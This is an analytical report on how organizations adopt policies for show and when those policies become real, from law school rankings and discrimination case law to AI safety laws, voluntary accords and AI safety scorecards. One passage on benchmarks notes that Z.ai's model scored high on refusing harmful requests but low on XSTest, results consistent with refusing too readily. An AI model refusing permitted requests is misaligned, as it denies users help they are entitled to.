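A company that adopts a policy for show can end up following it, a process sociologists call recoupling. They have observed it in a handful of organizations, but nobody has measured how common it is. In the best-known case, American law schools changed a great deal, but it isn't clear that their teaching improved.

### Law schools and their ranking

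The magazine U.S. News & World Report ranks American law schools every year, and deans disliked the ranking from the start. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed people in and around the schools and published the results mainly in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) and *The Discipline of Rankings* (2009). They found that schools had tried to keep the ranking from influencing how they operated, but had failed. Under Meyer and Rowan's theory, one would instead expect the schools to respond for show, with a new brochure for outsiders and the same teaching as before.

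Part of the reason was outside pressure. *Rating the Rankings* (Espeland and Sauder, 2009) explains that most educators criticized the ranking's methods but could not ignore its effect on applications and alumni opinion. When a new list came out, reactions inside schools ranged from champagne and bonuses to emergency meetings and fear of dismissal. Staff also internalized the ranking, feeling proud when their school rose and ashamed when it fell, even if they thought the formula was silly. Administrators who set out to manipulate the ranking had to study it closely, and many came to think in its terms.

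Schools made many real changes in response to the ranking. It counted the test scores of entering students, so schools moved scholarship money from applicants who needed it to applicants with high scores. It counted graduates' employment, so careers offices spent more time finding out whether former students had jobs. Surveys of reputation carried the most weight, so schools sent glossy brochures to professors elsewhere who might fill them in. Some changes only gamed the ranking. For example, a school could place weaker applicants in a part-time programme whose scores the ranking did not count.

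It is hard to see how most of this helped students. When a school pays a high-scoring applicant to turn down a rival, its average rises and the rival's falls, but the country has the same law students as before. The money also often comes at the expense of poorer applicants. Finding out whether graduates have jobs is more useful, since a school that knows its graduates are struggling can do something about it, but the phone calls take time away from advising students. Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, similarly summarize the research as showing that schools turned to activities that would raise their standing, though the benefits to students were less clear.

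The law schools therefore suggest that organizations cannot always satisfy a rating on paper alone. The schools changed their practice to fit the ranking, but that does not show that a rating improves what it is supposed to measure. The change may have widened the gap between means and ends.

The schools also had less room to manoeuvre than most companies do. One ranking dominated their field, whereas a company with a dozen raters can publicize its most favourable rating. Much of that ranking rested on numbers such as test scores, which a school could not raise by writing a policy.

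### Hiring people who believe in it

A policy adopted for show often needs staff to keep up appearances, and the staff may take it seriously. András Tilcsik (2010) described this in *From Ritual to Reality*, a study of a government agency in a post-Communist country. The agency adopted a formal, rule-based method of dividing its budget, but its senior officials, who had made their careers under the old system, kept allocating money at their own discretion. They objected to the new method on principle, although it did not threaten their interests and might have made the agency more efficient.

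To keep appearing to follow its official method, the agency needed people who could operate it, so it hired younger staff with the right training. The newcomers thought the method was a good idea. As they grew in number and influence and the older officials lost power, the agency began to divide its budget the way its rules had always required.

Something similar could happen at the drinks maker if it hires a hydrologist to make its water report look credible. The hydrologist might notice that two wells are running low, tell the plant managers, and a few years later be in charge of deciding where to drill. None of this would happen if the company gave the report to someone in communications, who would have no reason to look at the wells and might not understand the readings.

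Tilcsik studied only one agency, in a country where a whole generation of officials was leaving. In a stable company, opponents of a policy may stay for another twenty years.

### A new leader who enforces it

Recoupling can also come from the top and happen quickly. In *The Myth Incarnate*, Tim Hallett (2010) reports two years of observation at an urban elementary school in the United States. The school was officially committed to holding teachers accountable for their pupils' results, but in practice teachers ran their classrooms as they saw fit. Then a new principal set out to enforce the policy and began monitoring classrooms and standardizing the teachers' work.

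The policy began to govern what teachers did, and the school fell into turmoil. Teachers no longer knew what their job was or what anyone expected of them, a condition Hallett calls epistemic distress, and many turned against the principal. They had seen their old freedom as the way good teachers worked, not as a failure to comply. The kind of trust Meyer and Rowan describe had protected that freedom.

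Hallett studied the conflict and did not establish whether the pupils learned more. Enforcing an old policy is worthwhile only if the policy is good, and staff who have ignored it for years may know why it isn't. For example, if a new chief executive at the drinks maker enforced a forgotten water policy, plant managers might point out that half of its procedures were written for machines the company no longer owned.

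### Holding a company to its word

The most optimistic argument comes from *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), in which Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argue that critics are too quick to condemn a company whose statements about social responsibility run ahead of its practice. Such statements describe what the company aspires to be. They give employees an ideal to appeal to when they want money for a project, and they give outsiders a standard to quote. If companies could announce only what they had already achieved, they would set themselves fewer goals.

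The argument is theoretical, and it works better for precise promises than for vague ones. If the drinks maker has promised only to "use water responsibly", the finance department can turn down an employee's request for new valves by saying that the old ones already meet the promise.

In *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*, Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012) looked for this process in banking. They studied the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard under which banks assess the social and environmental risks of large projects, such as dams and pipelines, before financing them. They examined how the stories that banks and their critics told about the standard helped turn it from something banks had formally adopted into something both sides accepted as a valid answer to the problem. "Moral entrapment" in the title refers to the position of a bank that has claimed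 high moral standards and cannot easily dismiss a critic who asks it to meet them.

In an earlier German paper on the same standard, *Von rhetorischer zu organisationaler Realität?* (2011), Schoeneborn, Haack and Wickert distinguish a standard's breadth, or how many companies adopt it, from its depth, or how far it becomes established inside them. Breadth can be counted from a list of signatories, and talk can clearly increase it. The hopeful argument holds only if talk also increases depth, but a study of stories cannot measure changes in practice, such as how many loans a bank refused.

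Campaigners did try to hold the banks to their word. When the banks published a draft of the third version of the principles, BankTrack, which monitors what banks finance, contrasted their claim to follow a "gold standard" with their continued lending for tar sands, coal-fired power plants and Arctic drilling. It also complained that the draft, which came seven years after the previous version and followed fifteen months of talks, still might not be the commitment that affected communities needed.

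BankTrack exists to criticize banks, and the principles had never committed banks to stop lending for coal. A bank could assess a coal plant exactly as the standard required and then finance it. The final version, adopted in 2013, called for an analysis of lower-carbon alternatives for projects with very high emissions. Pressure seems to have expanded the banks' commitment, but only to include another analysis.

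### Environmental ratings and toxic emissions

Sharkey and Bromley's own study is better evidence that ratings can accompany physical changes, because it measures pollution. It uses environmental ratings from KLD Research and Analytics, a firm that served socially minded investors. KLD extended its coverage to the 1,000 largest listed US companies in 2001 and about 2,000 smaller ones in 2003. It chose companies by size, so they did not volunteer as members of an industry programme might.

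Sharkey and Bromley followed 252 companies from 2000 to 2004. Some received their first rating during these years and others never received one. The researchers took emissions from the same factory reports that King and Lenox used, and identified each company's peers by comparing product descriptions in annual filings. They asked whether a company polluted less when KLD rated more of its peers. Rated peers might matter because they make ratings more prominent, give customers and investors more alternatives, or provide examples to copy.

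On average, emissions were about 6.6% lower for each additional percentage point of a company's peers that had a rating. This effect came entirely from companies that had ratings themselves. The estimated drop was about 15% per point for companies with poor ratings and 9% for other rated companies, though the difference between the two was not statistically significant. For unrated companies, the drop was under 1% and could easily have been due to chance.

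The averages hide large differences between industries:

| Company's own rating | Where more rated peers went with lower emissions |
|---|---|
| Good, mixed or neutral | In every setting tested |
| Poor | Only in highly competitive or highly regulated industries |
| None | Only in highly regulated industries |

The row for poor ratings matters most to anyone who hopes that a bad score will shame a company into improving. Poorly rated companies did not respond to their peers when they had no competitors or regulators to worry about. But in competitive industries where the share of rated peers was about average, they increased their emissions relative to unrated companies. Sharkey and Bromley suggest that some may have chosen to focus on the market at the environment's expense.

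The size of the effect is hard to believe. At 6.6% per point, a rise of ten points in the share of rated peers would halve a company's emissions. Part of the explanation may be that the researchers used the logarithm of emissions, which measures proportional change. A company that went from 1,000 pounds to almost nothing counted as much as one that went from a million pounds to 1,000, so a few small polluters that stopped emitting could have strongly influenced the result. The study is more informative about which companies reduced their emissions than about how much pollution they avoided.

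The study also could not fully separate the effect of the ratings from that of other events. Because KLD expanded in two steps, the researchers could control for a steady trend but not for everything else that happened in 2001 and 2003. They did compare each company with itself over time and accounted for falling emissions among its peers. They acknowledge that without random assignment they cannot be sure that rated peers caused the cuts.

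Companies might also have reported less pollution without producing less. To check, the researchers compared companies based in states with frequent inspections to companies based elsewhere, reasoning that lying is riskier where inspections are common. The reported reductions were no smaller in the states with more inspections, which is evidence against widespread false reporting. The check is rough because it uses inspection rates from 2009 and goes by where a company has its headquarters, though its factories may be in other states.

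Real cuts on this timescale are plausible because some are cheap. Sharkey and Bromley cite a chemical company whose supervisors checked for leaks every four hours, and an electrical firm that reduced its copper emissions by cutting wire more accurately.

These findings seem to contradict those of Cornaggia and Cornaggia, who found almost no change in toxic releases when Sustainalytics gave environmental indicators more weight. But a company's first public rating is a bigger event than a small change in one of many weights. KLD also used emissions data and listed substantial emissions as a concern, so a company could improve its rating by cutting emissions. Neither study tracked whether companies later acted on policies they had adopted for show. Sharkey and Bromley had no record of which policies companies wrote, so their results are better evidence that ratings can improve conduct than that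 written policies turn into practice.

### When the promise stays on paper

Studies of recoupling are biased toward cases where it happened, because a researcher who spends two years in an organization where nothing changes has less to write about. Westphal and Zajac's study of 1980s pay plans helps correct for this bias because they counted every plan their sample of companies adopted. None of the 102 unused plans was put into use during the study, although some had been in place for several years.

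A pay plan is hard to recouple because it needs no staff who might come to believe in it, and the person with most to lose from it may have the power to keep it unused. But a policy with staff can also fail if they conclude that nobody means it. In *The Dangers of Decoupling* (2010), Tammy MacLean and Michael Behnam describe a financial company that kept its compliance programme separate from its sales operation. The programme reassured outsiders, but employees saw that it had no force and stopped respecting it, and improper selling became routine. The empty policy probably did more harm than having none, because it made outsiders less watchful.

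The staff who believe in a policy may also leave, which would stop the process Tilcsik observed. As an invented example, suppose the drinks maker has 40 people working on sustainability, and half of all new recruits believe in the water policy. If believers and sceptics both leave at 10% a year, the department will settle at 20 of each. If believers become frustrated and leave at 30% a year while sceptics still leave at 10%, it will settle at 10 believers and 30 sceptics, because three of each will leave every year and three of each will replace them. The company is still hiring the same mix of people, but the believers are now too few to win many arguments.

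### What makes each outcome more likely

Recoupling is more likely when the people in charge have little to lose from it. The officials Tilcsik studied disliked the budget rules but did not stand to lose from them, whereas the chief executives did stand to lose from their pay plans. The drinks maker's plant managers might come to accept water meters within a year or two, but they would fight much harder against a limit on how much they could bottle.

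The policy also has to give someone a reason and the means to act on it. A hydrologist with a budget and access to the plants can turn a document into a routine, but a committee that meets twice a year to hear a presentation probably can't. Without such a person, pressure has to come from outside, which requires a promise precise enough to quote and an audience the company can't ignore. Campaigners can't easily hold a company to a vague pledge, whether it is a bottler, a bank or an AI developer. Sharkey and Bromley's results suggest that even a public rating is not enough to change the worst performers without competition or outside enforcement.

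Real change can take years, because staff need that long to gain influence and a company may have to wait for old equipment to wear out. But leaving policies unused can also become a habit, as Westphal and Zajac found with pay plans and buybacks. A company that is slowly carrying out its policy should make some visible progress along the way, such as installing a first batch of meters or changing procedures at one plant. If the only change after three years is a longer policy, honest delay is no longer a likely explanation.

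## Why do courts, regulators and raters accept the form as proof?

A policy that a company doesn't put into practice can still protect it if courts, regulators or raters accept the policy as evidence of good conduct. American courts have often done so in employment discrimination cases. The sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied these cases from the early 1990s, argued that judges had learned what compliance looks like from the employers they were judging.

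### How a policy becomes evidence

Edelman's account begins with the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbade employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin but did not clearly define discrimination. Employers therefore had to work out for themselves what compliance meant, as Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains in a summary of Edelman's 1992 article.

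Employers responded with visible measures, such as equal opportunity offices, grievance procedures and written rules on discipline. Some of these worked, but many did little. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes companies that opened an equal opportunity office but gave its staff no real authority to change how managers behaved.

Professionals then spread these arrangements from one company to another. Employment lawyers told their clients that a grievance procedure would help protect them from lawsuits, and personnel managers came to regard one as good practice. Managers also broadened the purpose of the policies. A programme meant to counter racial discrimination might also cover differences in dress under the heading of diversity.

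In court, the employers' lawyers presented the same procedures as signs of fairness. Most federal judges had held leadership roles in organizations and represented large ones as lawyers, so this view was familiar to them. No discrimination statute explicitly required a particular office or procedure, but judges began to treat having one as a sign of good faith. Their rulings gave other employers a reason to adopt the same procedures, whether or not the procedures worked. Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, because the law's meaning comes partly from the organizations it is supposed to regulate. *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) gives the full account.

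### A complaint that had to go to the harasser

*Leopold v. Baccarat* shows how a flawed procedure can protect an employer. An employee of Baccarat, a maker of crystal glassware, said that her supervisor had subjected her to sexual verbal abuse. The company had a policy against harassment and a procedure for complaints. But under the policy, employees were to complain first to their immediate supervisor, who was the person she was accusing. The policy also did not promise to protect them from retaliation.

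She did not use the procedure. She testified that she and several colleagues were too afraid to. She took her case to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces discrimination law, and then to court, where she argued that Baccarat's policy fell short of the agency's guidance on both points.

Under two 1998 Supreme Court rulings, an employer can escape liability for some kinds of harassment by a supervisor if it took reasonable steps to prevent and correct harassment and the employee unreasonably failed to use them. Baccarat relied on this defence, and in 2000 a federal trial court in New York ruled for the company without a trial. The court wrote that "any reasonable policy will do". It acknowledged that Baccarat's policy sent complaints to the supervisor, but dismissed the employee's fears as "conclusory allegations".

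An appeals court upheld the decision in 2001. According to *Second Circuit Dismisses Harassment Claim* (2001), by KM&M, a law firm that represents employers, the court held that an employee who never complained internally must give a credible reason. Fear did not count as one without evidence that the company had ignored or resisted similar complaints, or had punished people for making them.

The rule has a sensible purpose, since a company can't correct harassment that nobody reports, and without the rule anyone could bypass a good procedure by claiming to be afraid. But if everyone at a company is too frightened to complain, no employee will have the evidence the court asked for.

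KM&M concluded that employers with an effective policy and trained supervisors can "frequently insulate themselves" from such lawsuits. Its summary does not mention that Baccarat's policy sent complaints to the supervisor, so a client reading it would learn that having a procedure won the case, but not how poor that procedure was.

### How often judges defer

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) measured how common such reasoning was in a random sample of 1,024 federal discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Law students recorded how judges treated 45 kinds of policies, offices and procedures. The study counted a judge as deferring if the judge treated one of these as a sign of fairness without asking whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it wasn't. A judge who examined adequacy even briefly was not counted as deferring, so the figures probably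 understate deference.

Deference became more common over time. In the trial courts, it appeared in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, the researchers found none before 1980, but it appeared in almost 30% of opinions by the mid-1990s. In a 1984 appeal, the judges did not question whether a hospital's staff reduction was genuine, although the plaintiff was the only person to lose a job.

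Other judges did check whether companies followed their own rules. In a 1986 case, a power company said it had refused to promote a woman because of its rule barring employees' relatives. The court ruled for the woman, finding that the company had often not applied the rule to men whose wives worked there and that the promotion would not have broken it anyway.

Krieger and colleagues then used the same opinions to test whether employers won more often when judges deferred to them. For each policy or procedure that a judge accepted without scrutiny, the employee's odds of winning at least part of the case fell by about two thirds. With one such policy, an employee who otherwise had an even chance would have about a 25% chance. If the judge had examined the policy and found it adequate, the chance would be about 23%, so an employer gained almost as much from an unexamined policy as from one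 found adequate.

When judges did examine a policy or procedure, they found it inadequate nearly half the time. They probably looked hardest where they already had doubts, so the policies they accepted on trust may have been better on average. Still, a failure rate that high makes it risky to assume that an unexamined policy works.

The study can't show that deference caused employees to lose. A judge may decide for the employer first and cite the policy afterwards, or may see no reason to examine a policy when the employee's case is weak. Krieger and colleagues doubt that judges were mainly looking for excuses to rule for employers. The link between deference and employee losses was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees, and it held when the researchers compared opinions by the same judge. Judges' politics therefore probably don't explain the link, but differences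 in the strength of the cases could.

### When a policy is reasonable evidence

A good reply to Edelman is that judges can't see into a manager's mind and have to decide on the evidence available. If careful employers are more likely than careless ones to have a grievance procedure, then having one is some evidence of care. Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when they had to rule on something they could not observe, which fits this reply. But judges were also most likely to defer when the employee lacked clout, which the reply does not explain.

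A grievance procedure is good evidence that an employer treats its staff fairly only if unfair employers are much less likely to have one. Suppose half of all employers are fair, and 90% of the fair ones have a procedure, compared with 30% of the unfair ones. The chance that an employer with a procedure is fair is then 90 ÷ (90 + 30), or 75%. Now suppose lawyers recommend the procedure to everyone, until 99% of fair employers and 95% of unfair ones have it. The chance drops to 99 ÷ (99 + 95), or 51%, so having a procedure is now almost no evidence of fairness. Not having one is still informative, because only 1% of fair employers lack it, compared with 5% of unfair ones. An employer without a procedure therefore has only a one in six chance of being fair.

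In these invented figures, the procedure becomes weaker evidence as it spreads. Yet judges in the study deferred more as such procedures became standard. The same arithmetic applies to ratings. Once nearly every drinks company has a water policy, a rater learns very little from finding one, though it still learns something when a company lacks one.

The kind of policy a company has also matters. Krieger and colleagues cite research in which plans with goals and timetables, for which outsiders held the company accountable, increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and networking programmes did little. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a commentary on Edelman's book, identifies when symbolic structures might be effective as a question for future research.

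The reply is more convincing for raters than for courts. A court can order a company to hand over its complaint files and can question managers under oath, but an analyst with a few hundred companies to score has neither power.

### When users know that a rating is weak

Some people who rely on a rating may know how little it proves. Clark and Newell (2013), in *Institutional Work and Complicit Decoupling across the U.S. Capital Markets*, studied professional firms that rate companies in those markets. The ratings began as a kind of policing, because the markets had suffered when investors relied only on what companies said about themselves. The raters did this at first, but over time the practice drifted from this purpose.

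Clark and Newell found that the ratings kept their legitimacy after being exposed, although Meyer and Rowan's theory implies that they should have lost it. Outsiders colluded in the "window dressing", and the practice had become so normal that people made only partial repairs. Clark and Newell call this complicit decoupling. They argue that it benefits most market participants but breaks the promise that the ratings would keep companies honest.

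This could easily happen with conduct ratings. Suppose a pension fund's analyst knows that the drinks maker's score rests largely on its policies. Replacing the rating would mean paying for research that rival funds do without. The rating also helps the analyst defend the choice if the investment goes wrong. The drinks maker likes its score and the rater likes having customers, so nobody has much reason to complain. By contrast, the shareholders who rewarded unused pay plans in the 1980s may not have known that the plans were unused.

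Investors who keep using a weak rating are not always complicit, because they can reasonably treat it as one rough signal among several. The problem is more serious when they present the rating to clients as proof of good conduct.

### California and Europe

AI regulators have a strong reason to look at developers' policies and procedures, because they can't wait for a catastrophe to find out who was careless. They also can't easily write detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months. Much of the new regulation therefore begins with a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its models.

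California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The state's attorney general enforces the law in court. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks, so officials don't have to rely on the framework alone.

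Baccarat's policy served as a defence in court, whereas a framework under SB 53 creates a duty that the developer can be fined for breaking. That should discourage developers from publishing promises they don't intend to keep, but it also gives them a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the 12 frameworks they studied used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. It would be hard to prove that a company had failed to do something it had only said it might consider. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

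The fine is also small for the largest developers. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in a little over ten minutes. Repeated violations would cost more, and a public lawsuit might do more damage than the fine.

The European Union relies on similar documents but has stronger powers. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can show that it complies by signing the act's voluntary Code of Practice, which requires it to send the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets its duties under the act.

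The European Commission's AI Office oversees compliance. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and restrict their sale. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would be $1.5 billion for the company with $50 billion in revenue. The power to evaluate models matters as much as the fine, because it lets officials check what a company says about its model against the model itself. Whether officials accept frameworks at face value will depend on how often they use that power.

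### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois' SB 315 requires independent third parties to audit the safety practices of frontier AI models every year, according to *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026), published shortly before the bill was signed. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. The law follows similar ones in California and New York, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026).

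An audit can show whether a developer follows its own procedures without showing whether those procedures make a model safe. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) describes the law as forcing the largest AI companies to prove that their systems are safe before the public can use them. That claim is much stronger than saying that someone will audit the companies' safety practices.

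### The White House Accord

In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which relies on voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves".

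The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December, the administration's AI task force agreed on dates with the six companies, which are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has committed to do:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
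| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The auditors and the board committees will do most of the checking, and each company hires its own auditor. President Trump also plans to create a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Because the pledges are voluntary, a company that misses a date may be embarrassed but breaks no law.

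A company could meet all three December deadlines by making a few appointments, signing a contract and publishing a plan. But a company that wanted a thorough audit would also have to start by hiring an auditor, and some of the six already let outside evaluators work inside the company. Meeting the first deadlines therefore won't show which companies are serious. The audits might, if they lead a company to fix or delay a model, but Stan notes that the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish.

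## Which items on AI safety scorecards can be met on paper?

About half of the items on one prominent AI safety scorecard, and all of the items on another, concern what a company has written, published or signed. Nonprofits produce both scorecards. They cannot watch a company's staff test a model, so they depend heavily on what the company chooses to publish.

### How reviewers grade nine companies

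The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, updates its *AI Safety Index* about twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition grades Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral on 37 indicators in six domains.

The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026. Most of it was public, including technical reports on models, company policies, research papers, test results and news stories. To fill gaps, they also sent each company a 35-question survey, with many of the questions about whistleblowing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, and the other four did not.

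Seven outside experts on AI research and governance then read the evidence and gave each company one letter grade per domain, though not every expert graded every domain. They used a written scale on which, for example, an A for risk assessment requires state-of-the-art testing and independent review, and an F means no credible assessment. The scale does not set how much each indicator counts, so one reviewer can treat a serious accident as decisive while another gives more weight to test results. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

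### Sorting the 37 indicators

The indicators are sorted below into preparedness, disclosure and performance, based on the institute's description of each one. These categories are this report's, not the institute's.

Elicitation refers to the methods testers use to bring out everything a model can do. An uplift trial compares how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without a model's help. Fine-tuning is further training, which can remove a model's safeguards. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company gives its model. A behaviour specification describes how the company wants the model to act.

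| Domain | Preparedness | Disclosure | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Bug bounties | Elicitation methods | Dangerous-capability tests; uplift trials; independent review of tests; outside testing before release |
| Current harms | None | None | Four sets of safety benchmarks; protection against fine-tuning; watermarking; user privacy; incidents and response; military use |
| Safety frameworks | Risk identification; risk analysis; risk treatment; risk governance | None | None |
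| Existential safety | Strategy for extreme risks | None | Monitoring and control of models used internally; safety research; support for outside research |
| Governance and accountability | Company structure; quality of whistleblowing policy | Publication of whistleblowing policy | Reporting culture and track record |
| Information sharing | EU Code of Practice; Seoul commitments; superintelligence statement | System prompts; behaviour specifications; G7 reporting; answering the institute's survey; incident reporting; openness about extreme risks | Engagement with safety legislation |
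| Total | 11 | 8 | 18 |

Preparedness and disclosure together account for 19 of the 37 indicators, or 51%. By Cornaggia and Cornaggia's count, the equivalent share at Sustainalytics was 47%.

Each domain makes up a sixth of the overall grade, so the four indicators on safety frameworks count for as much as the nine on current harms. If reviewers gave equal weight to every indicator within a domain, the share of preparedness and disclosure in the overall grade would be the average of the six domains' shares:

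(2/6 + 0/9 + 4/4 + 1/4 + 3/4 + 9/10) ÷ 6 ≈ 54%

Since reviewers choose their own weights, the real share could be higher or lower.

Some of the placements are debatable. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, costs money to run, and the indicator on incident reporting covers a company's record as well as its promises, so both could count as performance. But the indicators on user privacy, safety research and legislation rely partly on a company's terms of service, publications and public statements, so they could count as disclosure. The number of performance indicators could therefore range from 15 to 20.

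The 19 paper items also differ in how much a company must do to meet them. Publishing a system prompt gives outsiders information they can use, and changing a company's legal structure to put safety ahead of profit takes far more than writing a page of text.

### What the performance indicators rest on

As with ESG ratings, even the evidence on performance often comes from the company. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Its evidence on dangerous-capability tests comes from the companies' own reports. For watermarking, the reviewers' evidence sheet records a "yes" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, citing the Chinese standard that requires labels on AI-generated content and government efforts to enforce it. The legal duty is good reason to expect labels, but it doesn't show whether the products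 carry them. The index leaves out some practices because companies rarely disclose them, such as how much they spend on protecting their models from theft.

The four sets of benchmarks are the clearest exception, because outside researchers designed them and a company cannot raise its result by writing a policy. But none of the four had results for Meta's latest model. One of them, AIR-Bench, measures how often a model refuses requests it should refuse, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Z.ai's model had the highest score on AIR-Bench, at 0.94 out of 1, but by far the lowest, 0.46, on XSTest, which measures how well a model balances being helpful with being harmless. Those results would fit a model that refuses too readily, though they do not prove it.

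None of the nine companies had run an uplift trial on the model under review, and none mentioned an independent review of its safety tests. These were two of the more demanding performance indicators. But five companies had published a safety framework. Cost can't fully explain the difference, because publishing a whistleblowing policy is cheap and only Anthropic and OpenAI had done it.

Companies' grades are only loosely related to the share of a domain's indicators that concern preparedness or disclosure. Information sharing, where nine of the ten indicators are of this kind, was the only domain no company failed. But four companies failed governance, where three of the four indicators are also of this kind.

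### Signatures and survey answers

A company can meet three of the 37 indicators by signing three documents. Two are the EU's Code of Practice and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from a 2024 summit in Seoul. The third is an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A company can meet a fourth indicator by returning the institute's survey. With equal weights, these four would make up about 7% of the overall grade.

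Some signatures are harder for a company to give than others. Signing the EU code brings duties that a regulator can examine, and a company trying to build superintelligence would struggle to explain why it had signed a call to ban it. The credit for answering the survey is also easier to defend than it first appears, because a company can use its answers to disclose weaknesses. Z.ai used its reply to state that it had commissioned no outside testing before releasing its model. The index gives Z.ai some credit for answering, whereas Refinitiv's rules gave a company nothing for admitting that it lacked a policy.

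The Seoul commitments are a better example of symbolic compliance. Companies that signed them promised to publish a safety framework, but Stelling and colleagues list six that did not publish one, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai. A company can therefore earn credit on one indicator for signing without having published the framework it promised.

Pledges also earned companies a little credit in the domain on safety frameworks. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had no framework for reviewers to read, so the evidence sheets quoted the general commitments they had signed, marked as for reference only. The Future of Life Institute reports that all four gained some credit for signing, though one reviewer dismissed the pledges as generic. DeepSeek and Mistral still received an F for the domain. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, partly because reviewers also recognized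 that they had dedicated safety teams.

The Future of Life Institute lists ways for companies to raise their future scores "with relatively modest effort" on the index's web page. Two of the three suggestions for each of the three Chinese companies are to publish a framework with a governance structure and to establish and publicize a whistleblowing policy. The third is to do more safety research. Not all of the advice is about documents or takes only modest effort. The first suggestion for xAI is to build a substantial safety team.

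Publishing a new framework would not by itself raise a weak company's grade much. If Mistral published one that reviewers graded C, as they did Google DeepMind's, it would gain about 2 points in one of six domains, or 0.33 overall. Its score would double from 0.33 to 0.66, almost the same as xAI's 0.65, but it would still fail.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, grades only documents, so they matter much more in its scorecard. For the latest round, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, most borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into the same four groups as the index's framework indicators: how a company finds risks, how it decides which are acceptable, how it reduces them, and who makes and checks the decisions.

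SaferAI scores a framework 0% on a criterion if the framework doesn't mention the subject and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". This makes the criteria harder to satisfy than a yes-or-no question about whether a policy exists.

Scores were still low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues describe the criteria as an ideal that a young industry may not yet be able to reach.

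They also calculated that a framework combining the best provisions from all 12 companies would score 54%, using the top score on each of the 65 criteria and the study's weights. Anthropic, for example, scored 75% for describing an executive in charge of risk, while no other company scored above 25%. Microsoft did best on internal audit, with 50%. OpenAI and Naver both scored 90% for having a board committee on risk, although Naver scored only 10% overall.

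| Group of criteria | Median | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

### What a company could gain by copying

A company at the median score of 18% could triple it to 54% by copying the best passages from its competitors' frameworks, which would put it 20 points ahead of Anthropic. Stelling and colleagues reasonably take the 54% as a sign that stronger commitments are feasible, but it also indicates how much a company could raise its score by changing only the text of its framework.

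Stelling and colleagues list this among their study's limitations, under the heading "We Assess Presence of Commitments, Not Quality". A company could score well for setting a danger threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising an outside audit and then choosing an auditor with little expertise or independence. The score also doesn't depend on whether the company keeps its promises. Stelling and colleagues warn that they may overrate companies that write detailed commitments but don't follow them, and underrate companies that do good work but write little down.

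The largest gap is in governance, which covers the kinds of offices and committees that organizations have long created for show. Because the four groups of criteria count equally, a company with median scores throughout could gain (75 − 20) ÷ 4, or about 14 points, by copying only the best governance provisions. That would bring its total score to about 32%, just behind OpenAI's.

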